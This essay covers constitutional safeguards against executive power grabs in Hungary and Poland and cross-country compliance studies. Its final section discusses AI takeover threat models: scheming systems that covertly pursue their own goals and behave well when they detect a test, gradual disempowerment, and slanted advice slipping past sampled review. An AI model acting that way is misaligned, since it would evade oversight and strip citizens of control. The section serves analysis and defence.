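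The guardian also needs a way to compare a new electoral map with a new retirement age for judges, and it cannot just add up their separate effects. Suppose an abusive order has to get past a court, an ombudsman and an upper house, and each independently has a 50% chance of stopping it. The order succeeds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the time. Weakening one of the three, so that it stops only 30% of such orders, raises the figure to 17.5%, an increase of 5 points. Weakening all three raises it to 0.7³, or 34%, an increase of 22 points rather than the 15 that adding the separate effects would give. The last of the three changes does about twice as much damage as the first, although each weakens one institution by the same amount.

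Hungary's government often defended a disputed rule by pointing to a similar one in another European democracy. Kim Lane Scheppele, an American scholar who has studied Hungary's constitution for decades, calls the resulting system a "Frankenstate" because it combines parts that work acceptably elsewhere. Comparing each part with its foreign model doesn't show what the parts do together.

Courts are badly placed to review the cumulative effect of a series of laws. They decide the cases that applicants bring, usually about one statute and often within a time limit, so by the eighth bill it may be too late to challenge the first. Annulling only the eighth looks arbitrary if the other seven were just as harmful, while annulling all eight would upset years of decisions people have relied on. The judges would also have to find a common plan behind measures that each had its own justification. Colombia's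 court could consider the combined effect of a second and third presidential term in 2010 because both concerned the same office and the same man. A careful government also replaces the judges early, before they can review the later laws.

The European Union can assess a country as a whole under Article 7 of its founding treaty, which lets the member states suspend the voting rights of a government that seriously and persistently breaches the Union's values. The European Commission started the procedure against Poland in 2017, and the European Parliament started it against Hungary in 2018. But every other member state must agree that such a breach exists, and Hungary and Poland each promised to veto a finding against the other.

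### How Fidesz got two-thirds and what it changed first

In April 2010 Fidesz and its small Christian Democratic ally won 52.7% of the list vote and 263 of the 386 seats in parliament, or 68%. The difference came from the 176 single-member constituencies, because a party with half the vote across the country and a divided opposition wins nearly all of them. Fidesz won 173. It won only 90 of the 210 party-list seats, or 43%, because the system used some of them to compensate losing parties. A two-thirds majority required 258 seats, so with six fewer Fidesz could not have changed the constitution alone.

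Parliament could amend any part of the constitution in a single vote if 258 members, a two-thirds majority, agreed. Hungary had no eternity clause, no upper house and no compulsory referendum. The only other safeguard was a 1995 clause that required four-fifths of members to agree on the rules for drafting a new constitution. But a two-thirds majority could repeal that clause, and Fidesz used its own to do so in 2010.

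In July 2010, within weeks of taking office, Fidesz changed how Constitutional Court judges were nominated. Until then, a committee with one member from each party in parliament had nominated the judges, and parliament had elected them by a two-thirds vote, so even a government with two-thirds of the seats needed support from other parties. Fidesz gave each party seats on the committee in proportion to its strength in parliament, which allowed the governing side to nominate and elect judges alone. Hungarian law let anyone challenge a statute before the court, but this change was a constitutional amendment, and the judges had always declined to review the content of amendments.

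In October 2010 the court struck down a retroactive 98% tax on large severance payments to public employees. Three weeks later parliament amended the constitution so that the court could review tax and budget laws only for breaches of a few rights, such as human dignity, and then passed the tax again. In May 2011 the judges again annulled much of the tax, on the ground of human dignity. In July, a majority held that the court could not review the amendment that had cut its powers. India's judges had struck down an even broader limit on their powers in 1980. Fidesz also enlarged the Hungarian court from 11 judges to 15, lengthened their terms from nine years to twelve, and chose the new members.

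### The 2011 constitution and the Fourth Amendment

Parliament adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, on 18 April 2011 by 262 votes to 44. Fidesz and its ally had introduced the text only five weeks earlier. The Socialists and the green party LMP boycotted the debate, and there was no referendum. The president, a former Fidesz politician, signed it.

The Fundamental Law sharply reduced the number of people who could apply to the court. From 2012 people could complain only about laws that affected them personally. Only the government, the ombudsman or a quarter of the members of parliament (97 members) could bring a general challenge to a statute. The Socialists and LMP had won 75 seats between them in 2010, so they could apply only together with Jobbik, then a far-right party.

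A companion measure lowered the retirement age of ordinary judges from 70 to 62 and forced out more than 200 of them. In 2012 the Court of Justice of the European Union found the change unlawful, but it treated the case as age discrimination and did not examine how the departures affected the independence of the courts. By then the government had filled many of the senior posts with judges it wanted. According to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026), Fidesz later lifted the age limit for Constitutional Court judges so that five judges it preferred could stay.

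The new constitution also ended the term of András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, three and a half years early. He had criticised the government's changes to the judiciary. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2016, but he did not get his job back.

A new electoral law in December 2011 cut parliament to 199 seats, redrew the constituencies and abolished the second round of voting, in which opposition parties could unite behind one candidate. In 2014 Fidesz won 133 seats, the minimum for a two-thirds majority, even though its share of the list vote fell to 44.9%.

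The Constitutional Court made one more serious attempt to resist. In December 2012 it annulled many of the "transitional provisions" that Fidesz had passed alongside the constitution, because they were not really transitional and did not belong to the constitution's text. In March 2013 parliament responded with the Fourth Amendment, which put much of the annulled material into the constitution itself. The amendment also limited the court's review of constitutional amendments to whether parliament had followed the correct procedure, and it stripped the court's rulings from before 2012 of legal force. In May the court, where Fidesz had by then chosen more than half of the judges, rejected the ombudsman's procedural challenge to the amendment.

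During these three years, people used Hungary's protective rules to bring cases, and the court ruled against the government several times. Each time, the government changed the rule on which it had lost. It could do this because the same 258 votes in parliament were enough to change the court, the list of who could bring cases, and the constitution.

### Locks that outlast the party that made them

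A two-thirds requirement does not restrain a party while it holds two-thirds of the seats. Fidesz amended the constitution it had adopted fifteen times, most recently in April 2025. The requirement begins to restrain the government when the party loses power, because its successor will probably have a majority of less than two-thirds.

Hungary already had laws that needed a two-thirds majority to change, but Fidesz greatly extended the list. The Polish analyst Gizińska (2026) explains in *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* that the constitution came to reserve around 35 areas for such laws, from family policy to taxation. A party could have won a simple majority on a promise to change the tax system and then lacked the votes to do it.

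Long terms of office had a similar effect. Fidesz gave the heads of the main judicial and supervisory bodies terms of up to twelve years, while parliament sits for four. An official who starts a nine-year term shortly before an election can outlast the next two parliaments. Gizińska also describes a more dangerous combination of powers: a Budget Council that included Fidesz appointees could veto the state budget, and the president could dissolve parliament if it had not adopted a budget by the end of March. Officials chosen by a party that had lost an election could therefore have forced a new one.

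These devices closely resemble the ones that democracies use to protect themselves. Germany's constitutional judges, for example, also have entrenched twelve-year terms. But rival parties in Germany have had to agree on the judges because none of them could reach two-thirds alone, whereas in Hungary a single party reached the threshold, picked the officials and then made its opponents meet the same threshold to replace them. Elster's test for genuine precommitment was whether a rule hampers the people who made it as much as their rivals, and these rules were never likely to hamper Fidesz until it lost an election.

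### What Tisza has done with its majority

On 12 April 2026 voters ended sixteen years of Fidesz rule. Tisza, a centre-right party led by former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats with 53% of the vote, according to ConstitutionNet's *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy*. The electoral system had rewarded Fidesz for being the largest party, and it now did the same for Tisza, which won eight more seats than it needed to change the constitution.

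In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office. The limit counts past service, so it excludes Orbán, but it will also bind Magyar (Bayer, *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn*, 2026). On 13 July parliament passed a much larger package, the Seventeenth Amendment, by 139 votes to six while Fidesz boycotted the session (ABC News, *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president*, 2026).

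Parts of the package give up power. Parliament restored the Constitutional Court's right to review tax and budget laws and let the judges elect their own president again. It abolished the Budget Council's veto. It also removed taxation, public finances and several other subjects from the list of those that require a two-thirds majority, so a future government can undo Tisza's tax laws with a simple majority.

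The amendment also removes people from office. It ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024, on the day after it took effect. A new retirement age of 70 ended the terms of four of the fifteen Constitutional Court judges, including the court's president, Péter Polt. Anyone who has served in parliament for twelve years may no longer stand for it, which will bar 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from the next election. Tisza is a new party, so the rule barely affects it for now. By Elster's test, the limit on prime ministers looks like precommitment, while the limit on members of parliament looks much more like an attempt to bind somebody else.

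The government allowed only five days for public comments, although Hungarian law requires at least eight for an ordinary draft act, as the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) points out. Human Rights Watch objected that the constitution already provided for impeaching a president. But the Constitutional Court, whose judges Fidesz had chosen, would have decided the impeachment.

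In June, before the government published its draft, Sulyok had tried to stop his removal by asking the Constitutional Court whether an amendment could end an official's term early. Seven judges asked to withdraw because of a conflict of interest, and the court's president took the case off the agenda, according to Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026). Even if the court had heard the case, the Fourth Amendment of 2013 would have prevented it from reviewing the amendment's content. Fidesz had adopted that restriction to protect its own majority, but it now limited the court's ability to protect Fidesz's president.

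Sulyok could still have refused to sign, but the government had announced that it would start proceedings to remove him if he did. He signed, saying that he respected the letter of the law and had no choice, as The Irish Times' *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026) reports. He had also asked the Venice Commission for its view. In his questions, published in Sándor Palace's *Questions adressed to the Venice Commission* (2026), he argued that Hungarian law had never required the parties to agree on a president and that no European body had found fault with the rules. The government sent its own questions, and the Commission put both sets on the agenda for its session of 11 and 12 December, according to Sereg's *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* (2026).

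In the Verfassungsblog article, the Hungarian constitutional lawyer Nóra Chronowski defends the removal as openly stated, limited to a transition and consistent with Tisza's manifesto. She also argues that Sulyok had no standing as a defender of the rule of law. In 2025 he signed without comment an amendment that let a minister suspend the citizenship of dual nationals. This is a fair criticism of Sulyok, but it does not resolve the worry about precedent. A later two-thirds majority could cite 2026 as a precedent for ending the term of a president who had done the job well.

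Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, agree in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* that Sulyok's removal could be justified, but complain that the government barely explained it. They think the amendment did too little about the court, and they propose a better test than its age limit, which removes judges for being over 70 regardless of how they were chosen. They would have ended the terms of every judge whom Fidesz had elected without meaningful participation by the opposition, and given today's opposition a real role in choosing the successors, with safeguards against obstruction. Their test would remove more judges, but it addresses the actual fault in the appointments and would apply equally to judges whom Tisza chose alone. Parliament did not adopt such a rule, so Tisza can fill the four vacancies without anyone else's consent.

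The government calls all this temporary. On 4 December 2026 it published a draft law on how to prepare a new constitution. An advisory body would have 40 members, as Molnár (2026), in *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt*, sets out:

- the governing party would nominate ten;
- opposition parties in parliament would nominate six, and parties outside it four;
- civil society groups concerned with the rule of law would nominate seven;
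- law faculties and academic institutes would nominate ten;
- the bar association, the judges' council and the chief prosecutor would nominate one each.

Citizens can comment until 15 January. Magyar expects the work to take about a year and has promised a referendum. This process is far more open than the five-week one of 2011, and the governing party would hold only a quarter of the places on the body. But the body would have no power to decide anything, and the government would write the final text, as the political scientist Gábor Török points out in *Így készül az új alkotmány* (Gábor, 2026). Magyar has also said that the electoral law will have to change and that the next election will be held under the new rules. Fidesz did the same in 2011. If the new law makes it harder for one party to turn half the votes into two-thirds of the seats, Tisza will have given up the advantage that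 made its reforms possible.

### Poland without the votes

With nine fewer seats, Tisza would have been in the position of the Polish government that took office in December 2023. In 2015, PiS had won 235 of the 460 seats in the lower house with 37.6% of the vote, partly because about a sixth of the votes went to parties below the threshold for entering parliament. PiS was far short of the 307 seats needed to amend the constitution, so it used ordinary statutes and broke the constitution where statutes were not enough.

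The first target was Poland's Constitutional Tribunal. President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, refused to swear in three judges whom the previous parliament had lawfully elected, and swore in candidates chosen by PiS instead. The conditions for review were met, applicants brought a case, and the tribunal ruled that the three elections had been valid, but the president did not comply. The government later refused to publish several of the tribunal's rulings. PiS appointees controlled the tribunal by the end of 2016. A statute of December 2017 then let parliament choose most members of the council that nominates judges. Judges had previously chosen these members themselves. Well over 2,000 judges have since received posts through the altered council.

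The EU's Court of Justice had more success. In October 2018 it ordered Poland to suspend a law that had lowered the retirement age of Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65. The government gave way within weeks, and the judges went back to work. In the Hungarian case the court had ruled only after successors were in place, and on the narrower ground of age discrimination. In Poland it acted early and later based its judgment on judicial independence.

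In October 2023 PiS again came first, but three opposition groups led by Donald Tusk together won 248 seats. They could form a government but could not amend the constitution or override a presidential veto. An override takes three-fifths of the votes cast, or 276 if everyone votes. Duda sent their bills to reform the judicial council and the tribunal for review by the tribunal itself. His term ended in August 2025, but Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS supported, narrowly won the election to replace him. Nawrocki's term runs until 2030, beyond the next parliamentary election.

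Tusk's government therefore looked for ways around these obstacles. In December 2023 its culture minister used company law to dismiss the managers of public television and radio, bypassing the council that PiS had created to appoint them. In January 2024 the justice minister declared that the national prosecutor had never validly held his post, because of a flaw in his return from retirement two years earlier. From March 2024 the government stopped publishing the tribunal's rulings. The government had legal arguments for each step. For example, the European Court of Human Rights had held in 2021 that a panel of the tribunal containing one of the irregular judges was not a lawful court. But these arguments do not justify refusing to publish every ruling, whoever sat on the panel. PiS had also begun its own changes by deciding which rulings deserved publication.

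Tusk called his approach "militant democracy" (Eijkelenberg 2026, in *Symposium on Militant Constitutionalism Part II*). Eijkelenberg cites the political scientists Stanley Bill and Ben Stanley, who describe a vicious cycle in which each winner claims the right to reshape institutions because the previous winner did. Several Polish institutions now have authority with only one political camp.

| Election winner | Share of votes | Share of seats | Enough seats to amend the constitution |
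|---|---|---|---|
| Fidesz, 2010 | 52.7% | 68% | Yes |
| Fidesz, 2014 | 44.9% | 67% | Yes |
| PiS, 2015 | 37.6% | 51% | No |
| Polish opposition groups, 2023 | 53.7% | 54% | No |
| Tisza, 2026 | 53% | 71% | Yes |

Tisza and the Polish opposition won almost the same share of the vote. Because Hungary and Poland have different electoral systems, Tisza gained the power to remove the obstacles left by the previous government in three months, while the Polish opposition faced such obstacles for years.

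### Whether more guardrails would have helped

Eijkelenberg, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Amsterdam, concludes from Hungary and Poland that legal safeguards have reached their limit. He sees militant constitutionalism as the latest form of a post-war habit of answering every political danger with more constitutional law, and compares it to endlessly shoring up a building, which may weaken the structure. He argues that as law takes more questions out of politics, politicians have more reason to fight for control of the courts. Populist parties then gain support from people who resent judges for, as they see it, overruling them. Those parties base their claim to rule on the will of the people, so defeat at the polls hurts them more than defeat in court, and it was voters who removed both Fidesz and PiS.

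He also points out that many supporters of strong locks welcomed Tisza's two-thirds majority precisely because it could get past Hungary's legal constraints. He asks how they can justify that and still call on the next government to respect such constraints. Fazekas and colleagues' criterion partly answers this, since it distinguishes officials whom rival parties chose together from those whom one party imposed. But a government that decides which officials belong in which group will usually be judging its own case.

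Eijkelenberg's account of where populism comes from is weaker. Resentment of judges had little to do with Fidesz's victory in 2010, which came after a Socialist prime minister admitted in a leaked speech to lying about the economy and after the financial crisis forced Hungary to seek an international rescue loan. Eijkelenberg does not propose abolishing legal safeguards, and his argument that voters were decisive does not explain what kept the elections competitive enough for voters to decide the outcome.

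Defenders of entrenchment can reply that locks allow time for such elections. Fidesz rewrote Hungary's electoral system to suit itself, but Poland's constitution requires proportional elections to the lower house, and PiS never had the votes to change that. In 2023 PiS won 35.4% of the vote and 42% of the seats, and lost power. Under a system like Hungary's, it might well have kept its majority as the largest party, although the opposition would probably have run joint candidates. PiS governed for eight years and Fidesz for sixteen. The amendment threshold may have made the difference, but two countries are too few to prove it, and Hungary's opposition was also weaker and more divided for most of that time.

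The same threshold now stops Tusk's coalition from repairing the tribunal by constitutional amendment, so a rule that slows subversion can also slow repair. Drafters can reduce this problem by entrenching the rules that keep the next election open and leaving taxes and budgets to ordinary majorities. Officials also need secure terms, but a long term should be protected only if more than one party had to agree on the appointment.

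## What cross-country data say about constitutional safeguards

Two economists at the University of Hamburg studied 1,262 periods in office in 157 countries between 1950 and 2015 to see whether leaders do less damage to constitutions that contain the safeguards lawyers usually recommend. For most of those safeguards, they found no sign of less damage.

### Eleven rules and how leaders behaved under them

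Each period in office is an unbroken stretch under one leader. The average was 6.1 years, and the longest was King Hussein of Jordan's 48. The economists measured damage using Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that collects expert ratings of political systems, including how far members of the executive respect the constitution. This rating ranges from never violating it to violating it whenever they want without legal consequences. The economists compared the rating for the year before a leader took office with the rating for the year before the leader left, so that a coup ending the period would not affect the result. They treated any improvement as no change because they wanted to know only whether rules prevent decline.

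They then recorded whether each constitution contained eleven rules:

- at least one unamendable provision;
- a limit of one or two terms for the head of state;
- a power for the head of state to issue decrees alone;
- a power for the head of state to grant pardons;
- a declaration that the judiciary is independent;
- recruitment of civil servants on merit;
- separate rights to form political parties, to join trade unions and to associate freely;
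- freedom of the press;
- a right to overthrow the government in certain circumstances.

The list includes the decree and pardon powers as suspected dangers, not safeguards. The economists used a regression to estimate how strongly each rule was associated with decline, holding the other rules constant. They also controlled for whether the country was a democracy, whether it had a presidential system, how the leader had come to power, how long the leader stayed, and how well the previous government had respected the constitution. Leaders can rewrite rules while in office, so the economists repeated the analysis using the rules each leader had inherited. The results were almost identical.

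| Periods compared | Went with more decline | Went with less decline |
|---|---|---|
| All | Presidential system; right to form parties | Democracy |
| High-income countries | Right to form parties; press freedom | Unamendable provisions |
| Leaders who took power irregularly, for example in a coup | Decree powers | Democracy |
| Countries without independent courts | Decree powers; presidential system | |
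| Countries not democratic for at least ten years | Decree powers | |
| Asia | | Right to overthrow the government |

Across the whole sample, term limits, unamendable provisions and declarations of judicial independence made no detectable difference. Presidential democracies did no better than non-democracies, but this disadvantage disappeared where independent courts could check the president.

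The economists had expected that a right to form parties would protect the constitution. They suggest that enemies of democracy may exploit the right, which would support the case for militant democracy. But a constitution can guarantee the right and still allow bans, as Germany's does, so the result is very weak evidence about whether banning parties works.

### Why the results are hard to read

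Recording a safeguard only as present or absent treats very different rules as the same. Germany's eternity clause gets the same entry as Bangladesh's, which even protected the display of an official portrait. Poland's constitution declares the courts independent, but PiS took control of judicial appointments through ordinary statutes.

Another problem is that the entry for term limits records limits on the head of state, while the study measures the behaviour of the head of government. In a parliamentary system these are different people. Hungary limited its largely ceremonial president to two terms throughout Orbán's sixteen years as prime minister, so the data would show a term limit that never applied to him. Mixing cases like this with limits on powerful presidents makes any effect of term limits look smaller than it is.

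The measure of damage is also poorly suited to step-by-step subversion. The two largest declines in the sample were open breaches. General Juan Velasco Alvarado seized power in Peru in 1968 and later expropriated the newspapers, and President Juan María Bordaberry of Uruguay dissolved the legislature in 1973 and ruled by decree. A president who persuades parliament to repeal a term limit, and then serves a third term, has respected the amended constitution. Experts may mark such a president down anyway, but they are asked about violations. They also rate many past decades already knowing how a leader turned out. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for some raters being harsher than others, but it cannot remove an error that most of them share.

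Countries also tend to adopt safeguards because they have reason to fear they will need them. Suppose that a rule reduces the share of leaders who damage the constitution from 50% to 30% in high-risk countries, and from 20% to 10% in low-risk ones. Suppose also that most high-risk countries have adopted the rule and most low-risk countries have not.

| | Leaders under the rule | Of whom cause damage | Leaders without the rule | Of whom cause damage |
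|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk countries | 80 | 24 | 20 | 10 |
| Low-risk countries | 20 | 2 | 80 | 16 |
| All | 100 | 26 | 100 | 26 |

In these invented figures, the rule prevents much damage in every country, yet a simple comparison makes it look useless. The economists remove part of this distortion by comparing leaders who inherited similar levels of respect for the constitution, but they can't adjust for everything drafters knew, such as which generals were restless. Using inherited rules doesn't help either, because earlier drafters had the same fears.

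The results for particular groups of countries need even more caution. The economists divide the sample in two by income, by how leaders took power, by length of democracy and by independence of the courts. Testing eleven rules in each of the resulting eight groups makes 88 tests. If no rule had any effect, about four or five of those tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The economists discuss six results that pass. The one for decree powers is the most believable because it appears in three groups and has an obvious explanation, but those groups overlap heavily. The benefit of unamendable provisions in rich countries appears only when the sample is divided by income. It may be real, since such provisions need a court that can enforce them, but it could also be due to chance.

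### What happens after a new constitution

Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt later built a database that compares the text of constitutions with what governments do, covering 14 constitutional rules in 175 countries from 1900 to 2020. They found that governments comply more with constitutions under which a head of state or government can lose office for violating them. Honduras's automatic removal clause was a badly drafted penalty of this kind, and the finding is a reason to draft such penalties better rather than abandon them. Still, politicians who agree to a removal procedure may be more law-abiding to begin with.

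Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt (2025), in *Can new constitutions tighten the reins?*, tracked compliance before and after constitutional changes in 171 countries between 1951 and 2020. New constitutions led to lasting improvements in compliance in democracies but only small and brief ones elsewhere. In an earlier draft of the paper, new constitutions protected on average over one more of the 14 rules than the old ones had. This is evidence against the possibility that compliance improved because leaders removed the rules they disliked and obeyed the rest. But the 14 rules are mostly rights, and a government can keep all of those rights while changing who appoints the judges, as Fidesz did.

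The draft also found that becoming a democracy raised compliance by 0.202 on the study's scale, about three times the 0.066 rise in the year after a new constitution. Amendments had only a slight, temporary effect. In countries that were already democratic, compliance had been rising before they adopted a new constitution, and the draft found no extra gain from adopting it. The later finding of lasting gains in democracies is consistent with this if most of those gains came in countries that had only just become democratic.

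Some of the gain may also be recovery from an earlier fall. The draft estimates that compliance fell by a total of 0.060 over the three years up to and including adoption, then rose by 0.085 over the next two. If so, about 70% of the rise only made up for the fall, though the estimates of the fall are too imprecise to be sure it happened. A fall would be unsurprising, because countries often write constitutions after a breakdown. *Coups and Constitutional Change* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) puts the chance of a new constitution after a successful coup at 42%, and most of the resulting texts resemble those of other autocracies.

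How a constitution is made also seems to matter. Schnelle (2026) found that governments comply better with constitutions that rival parties drafted together, but found no such effect from mass participation. On that evidence, Hungary's opposition parties should care more about their six seats on the planned advisory body than about the promised referendum.

Chilton and Versteeg (2025) argue in *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation* that adding rights to a constitution can weaken protection in practice, because a long list gives governments excuses to ignore the rights they dislike. They tested this with a survey experiment during a constitutional referendum in Chile, a case study and data from many countries between 1946 and 2018. Their argument is hard to reconcile with the draft's finding that new constitutions contain more rules and governments obey them better. Both could be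 true if a new constitution raises compliance for a while and each additional right lowers it a little.

### Populists in parliament and in government

The case for banning a party before it governs depends partly on when the damage starts. Gutmann and Rode's *Bend It like Bolsonaro* (2025) found that constitutional compliance falls once populist parties enter government, mainly through weaker political and civil rights. Populist parties that sat in parliament without governing had no systematic effect. Parties mattered more than individual leaders, which suggests that barring one candidate may achieve little if the party nominates another.

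However, Gutmann and Rode's *Populism and constitutional compliance*, an earlier version of the research, reported that the rise of populists in parliament was already harmful. If that were right, keeping a party out of government would not be enough. The result for populists in government is the same in both versions, but the result for parliament changed between drafts, which makes it a weak basis for policy.

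Kyriacou and Trivin (2024) found that populist governments weakened the rule of law on average, and did more harm where it was already weak. They studied up to 51 cases between 1928 and 2019, comparing each country with a weighted combination of others that had followed a similar path until the populists took over. This is a problem for constitutional safeguards, since the countries that most need them are also the least able to enforce them. *Culture and constitutional compliance* (Gutmann, Lewczuk-Czerwińska and colleagues, 2026) compared 115 countries and found better compliance with constitutions in more individualistic societies. It also concluded that the effect of formal rules depends on the informal ones around them.

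Constitutional changes made by populist governments are not always harmful. In *Populists in power, constitutional change, and democratic backsliding*, König and Swalve compared democracies in Europe and Latin America. They scored each government by how populist its parties were and how much weight each party had, then looked at the quality of democracy after constitutional changes. In Europe, changes under populists weakened both liberal institutions and political participation. In Latin America, they improved liberal institutions overall but not participation. Ecuador's democracy declined sharply and then recovered, both times under a populist government.

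König and Swalve warn against generalising from famous cases such as Hungary, because people rarely notice the populists who leave a constitution intact. But their averages can hide the destruction of term limits in one country behind mild improvements in several others. The Latin American result gives drafters a reason to protect a few specific rules rather than make all amendments harder.

### Proposals that nobody can test yet

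The two Hamburg economists also proposed safeguards that few or no countries have tried, or that lack detailed records. Researchers can at least check some of these against individual cases.

One proposal would require two successive parliaments to approve an amendment, unless about 90% of members agree to skip the wait. Most countries that now impose such a delay are Scandinavian democracies, so its effect is hard to separate from the other things that keep them stable. The waiver would let a country respond to a real emergency, but in El Salvador Bukele's party alone held 54 of the 60 seats, exactly 90%. Also requiring votes from more than one party would have made the waiver harder for him to use, though his allies in the chamber might have supplied those votes.

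A second proposal would prohibit constitutional amendments during and immediately after a state of emergency. In 2017 Turkey replaced its parliamentary system with a powerful presidency while an emergency was in force. In 1975, during India's emergency, Indira Gandhi's government passed the amendment protecting her election. The ban would have stopped both changes if judges had been willing to enforce it. Drafters would need to set the length of the waiting period, or a government could lift the emergency and amend the constitution the next day. They would also need to control who can declare an emergency, because a president could otherwise declare one to block an amendment reducing presidential power. The ban would not have prevented Fidesz's rewriting of Hungary's constitution, which happened in normal times.

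Decrees would expire automatically, and parliament could cancel them sooner. The economists cite Argentina, where presidents issued about 25 emergency decrees between 1853 and 1989, and Carlos Menem issued 336 in the next five years. An expiry date works only if someone other than the president decides whether to renew the decree. Germany's Enabling Act had an expiry date, but the regime kept extending it.

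The economists also recommend proportional representation, reasoning that a party would then need two-thirds of the votes to win two-thirds of the seats. Turkey's proportional system did not ensure this in 2002 because its high threshold kept most of the AKP's rivals out of parliament. The threshold therefore needs as much protection as the voting system, but only about one constitution in five contains electoral rules.

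Their last line of defence is the civil service. German civil servants who believe an order is unlawful must tell their superior and, if the superior insists, the next level up. They have to carry out the order only if that second official confirms it. The economists would add protection for whistleblowers. The procedure slows an unlawful order and makes two senior officials take responsibility for it, which may be enough to stop a nervous minister. It is much weaker when the order comes from the top, or when each measure is lawful by itself and an honest official has nothing to object to.

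## How AI systems could gain power through lawful channels

German civil servants can slow an unlawful order because the government needs them to carry it out. If software did their work, the government would no longer need their consent, and installing the software would break no law. Power could pass to AI systems, or to the people who control them, through a long series of such decisions, much as Fidesz took control of Hungary through measures that each looked ordinary.

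### Three cases that need different rules

An AI system might covertly pursue goals at odds with what people want from it, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call "scheming" in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They are most concerned about systems that a company uses only internally, where outsiders cannot examine them. A company that unknowingly used a scheming system for AI research would give it access to valuable resources and let it help build later systems.

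People could also take control using AI that does exactly what they tell it to. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats this "human takeover" as a separate danger from a takeover by AI. Making AI systems obedient reduces the danger of scheming, but it could make a human takeover easier, since an obedient system will not refuse to help.

AI systems could also gain power without anyone intending it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition will push companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to AI, because those that refuse will fall behind. People could then lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if every system followed its owner's instructions.

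Militant democracy was designed for opponents who have aims. A court could examine the plans of a minister who wanted to seize power with AI, much as it examines a party's programme. Evidence about a scheming AI system would have to come from tests and monitoring, and the system might behave well whenever it detected a test. If AI gained power without any person or system intending it, a rule triggered by bad intentions would never apply. The rule would need a different trigger, such as the share of important decisions that AI makes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring this share for large companies.

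One case can also lead to another. A government that automates its police to save money may not want to abolish elections, but its successor would inherit a police force that cannot refuse an order.

### Why states need their people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that states serve their citizens because citizens can vote governments out and because governments depend on citizens for labour, taxes and military service. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services and has to avoid driving them to mutiny.

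AI could weaken each of the ways a government depends on people. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national output for over a century. If AI did most of the work, the government would collect most of its taxes from the companies that ran the AI. With automated surveillance and weapons, it would need fewer police and soldiers. AI could also draft and interpret laws that few people could understand without its help.

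Suppose a government gets 80 of every 100 units of revenue from taxes on people's work and spending, and a tenth of the population stops working and paying taxes in protest. The government loses 8 units. If AI companies come to supply 80 of the 100 units and people only 20, the same protest costs the government 2. The people have kept every legal right but lost three-quarters of their bargaining power. That power is part of the answer to Levinson's question of why anyone obeys a constitution.

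The closest comparison is with "rentier states", which live mainly on oil or similar income. Their governments need little tax from ordinary citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, which suggests that well-established institutions can survive a change in where the government's money comes from. Norway still needs human officials, soldiers and workers, though, so its case doesn't show whether those institutions would also survive if AI replaced these people.

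Pensioners are another apparent counterexample. Most no longer work, yet governments try to win their support because votes still decide who governs. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners' votes are safe because the state needs the rest of the electorate to cooperate. Nobody knows how secure the right to vote would be in a state that needed hardly anyone, because no such state has existed.

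If the state taxed AI profits and shared out the money, people who had lost their wages would still have an income, but they would depend on the government for it while the government depended less on them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this would shift the problem from the economy to the state. They also say that nobody yet has a plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

### Five lawful channels

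An AI system can have influence without legal authority, because people with authority can act on what it produces. They could do so in at least five ways.

| Channel | The lawful act | Why it is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | An official signs decisions that a system has prepared | Staff who could do the work leave or lose the skill |
| Procurement | A ministry buys a system from a company | Records and procedures come to depend on the supplier |
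| Advice | A minister follows a system's recommendations | Nobody can show that ignoring them would have worked better |
| Persuasion | A system addresses voters or supplies legislators with arguments | People hold the resulting opinions as their own |
| Ownership | A company buys assets on a system's advice | Property law protects the company |

Delegation to an AI system is easy to reverse at first, because officials can stop using it. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that AI will soon replace. If a ministry stopped training tax inspectors for that reason, within ten years it might have nobody able to do the work. The minister could still legally switch the system off, but doing so would halt tax collection.

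Advice is harder to regulate, because a constitution cannot sensibly forbid ministers to take good advice. Kulveit and colleagues foresee politicians who formally make every decision but ask AI what laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. Senior executives already consult AI in their work. Stix and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, describing his new routine: "I think with AI and work with my colleagues".

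Officials who check only a sample of the advice can easily miss occasional bias. Suppose a ministry receives 1,000 recommendations a year, ten of which are slanted in favour of the system's supplier, and officials examine 20 at random. They have about an 18% chance of seeing even one of the ten. To raise that chance to 90%, they would have to examine more than 200, and they would still have to recognise the slant. They could improve their odds by concentrating on decisions that affect the supplier, but only if they already suspected that the advice favoured it.

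The problem is worse if the supplier has better systems than anyone else. Stix and colleagues warn that companies may keep their most advanced AI for internal use and apply it to further research, which would widen their lead. They think the resulting power could build up undetected and disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. A government that depended on such a company for advice could not get a second opinion from an equally capable adviser, and it might need advice about the company itself.

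Persuasion is the oldest of these channels, and free speech law protects most of it. Kulveit and colleagues compare it with the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence public attitudes and the law. AI companies already have a reason to oppose regulation that would cut their profits. AI makes it possible to hold a separate, patient conversation with every voter, perhaps through an AI companion the voter already trusts.

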